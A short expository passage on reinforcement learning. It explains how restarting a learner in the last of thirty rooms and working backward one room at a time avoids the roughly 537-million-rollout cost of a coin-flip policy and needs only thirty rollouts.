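Restarts can also avoid the exponential number of rollouts that the all-success objective requires, but only if the learner works backward from the last room. With thirty rooms and a coin-flip policy, a rollout that starts with the right lever in the first room succeeds about once in 537 million attempts. If the learner instead starts in the last room with no earlier mistakes, trying one lever reveals which one is right. It then moves back one room at a time, trying one lever in each and using the levers it has already found in the later rooms, so thirty rollouts are enough.
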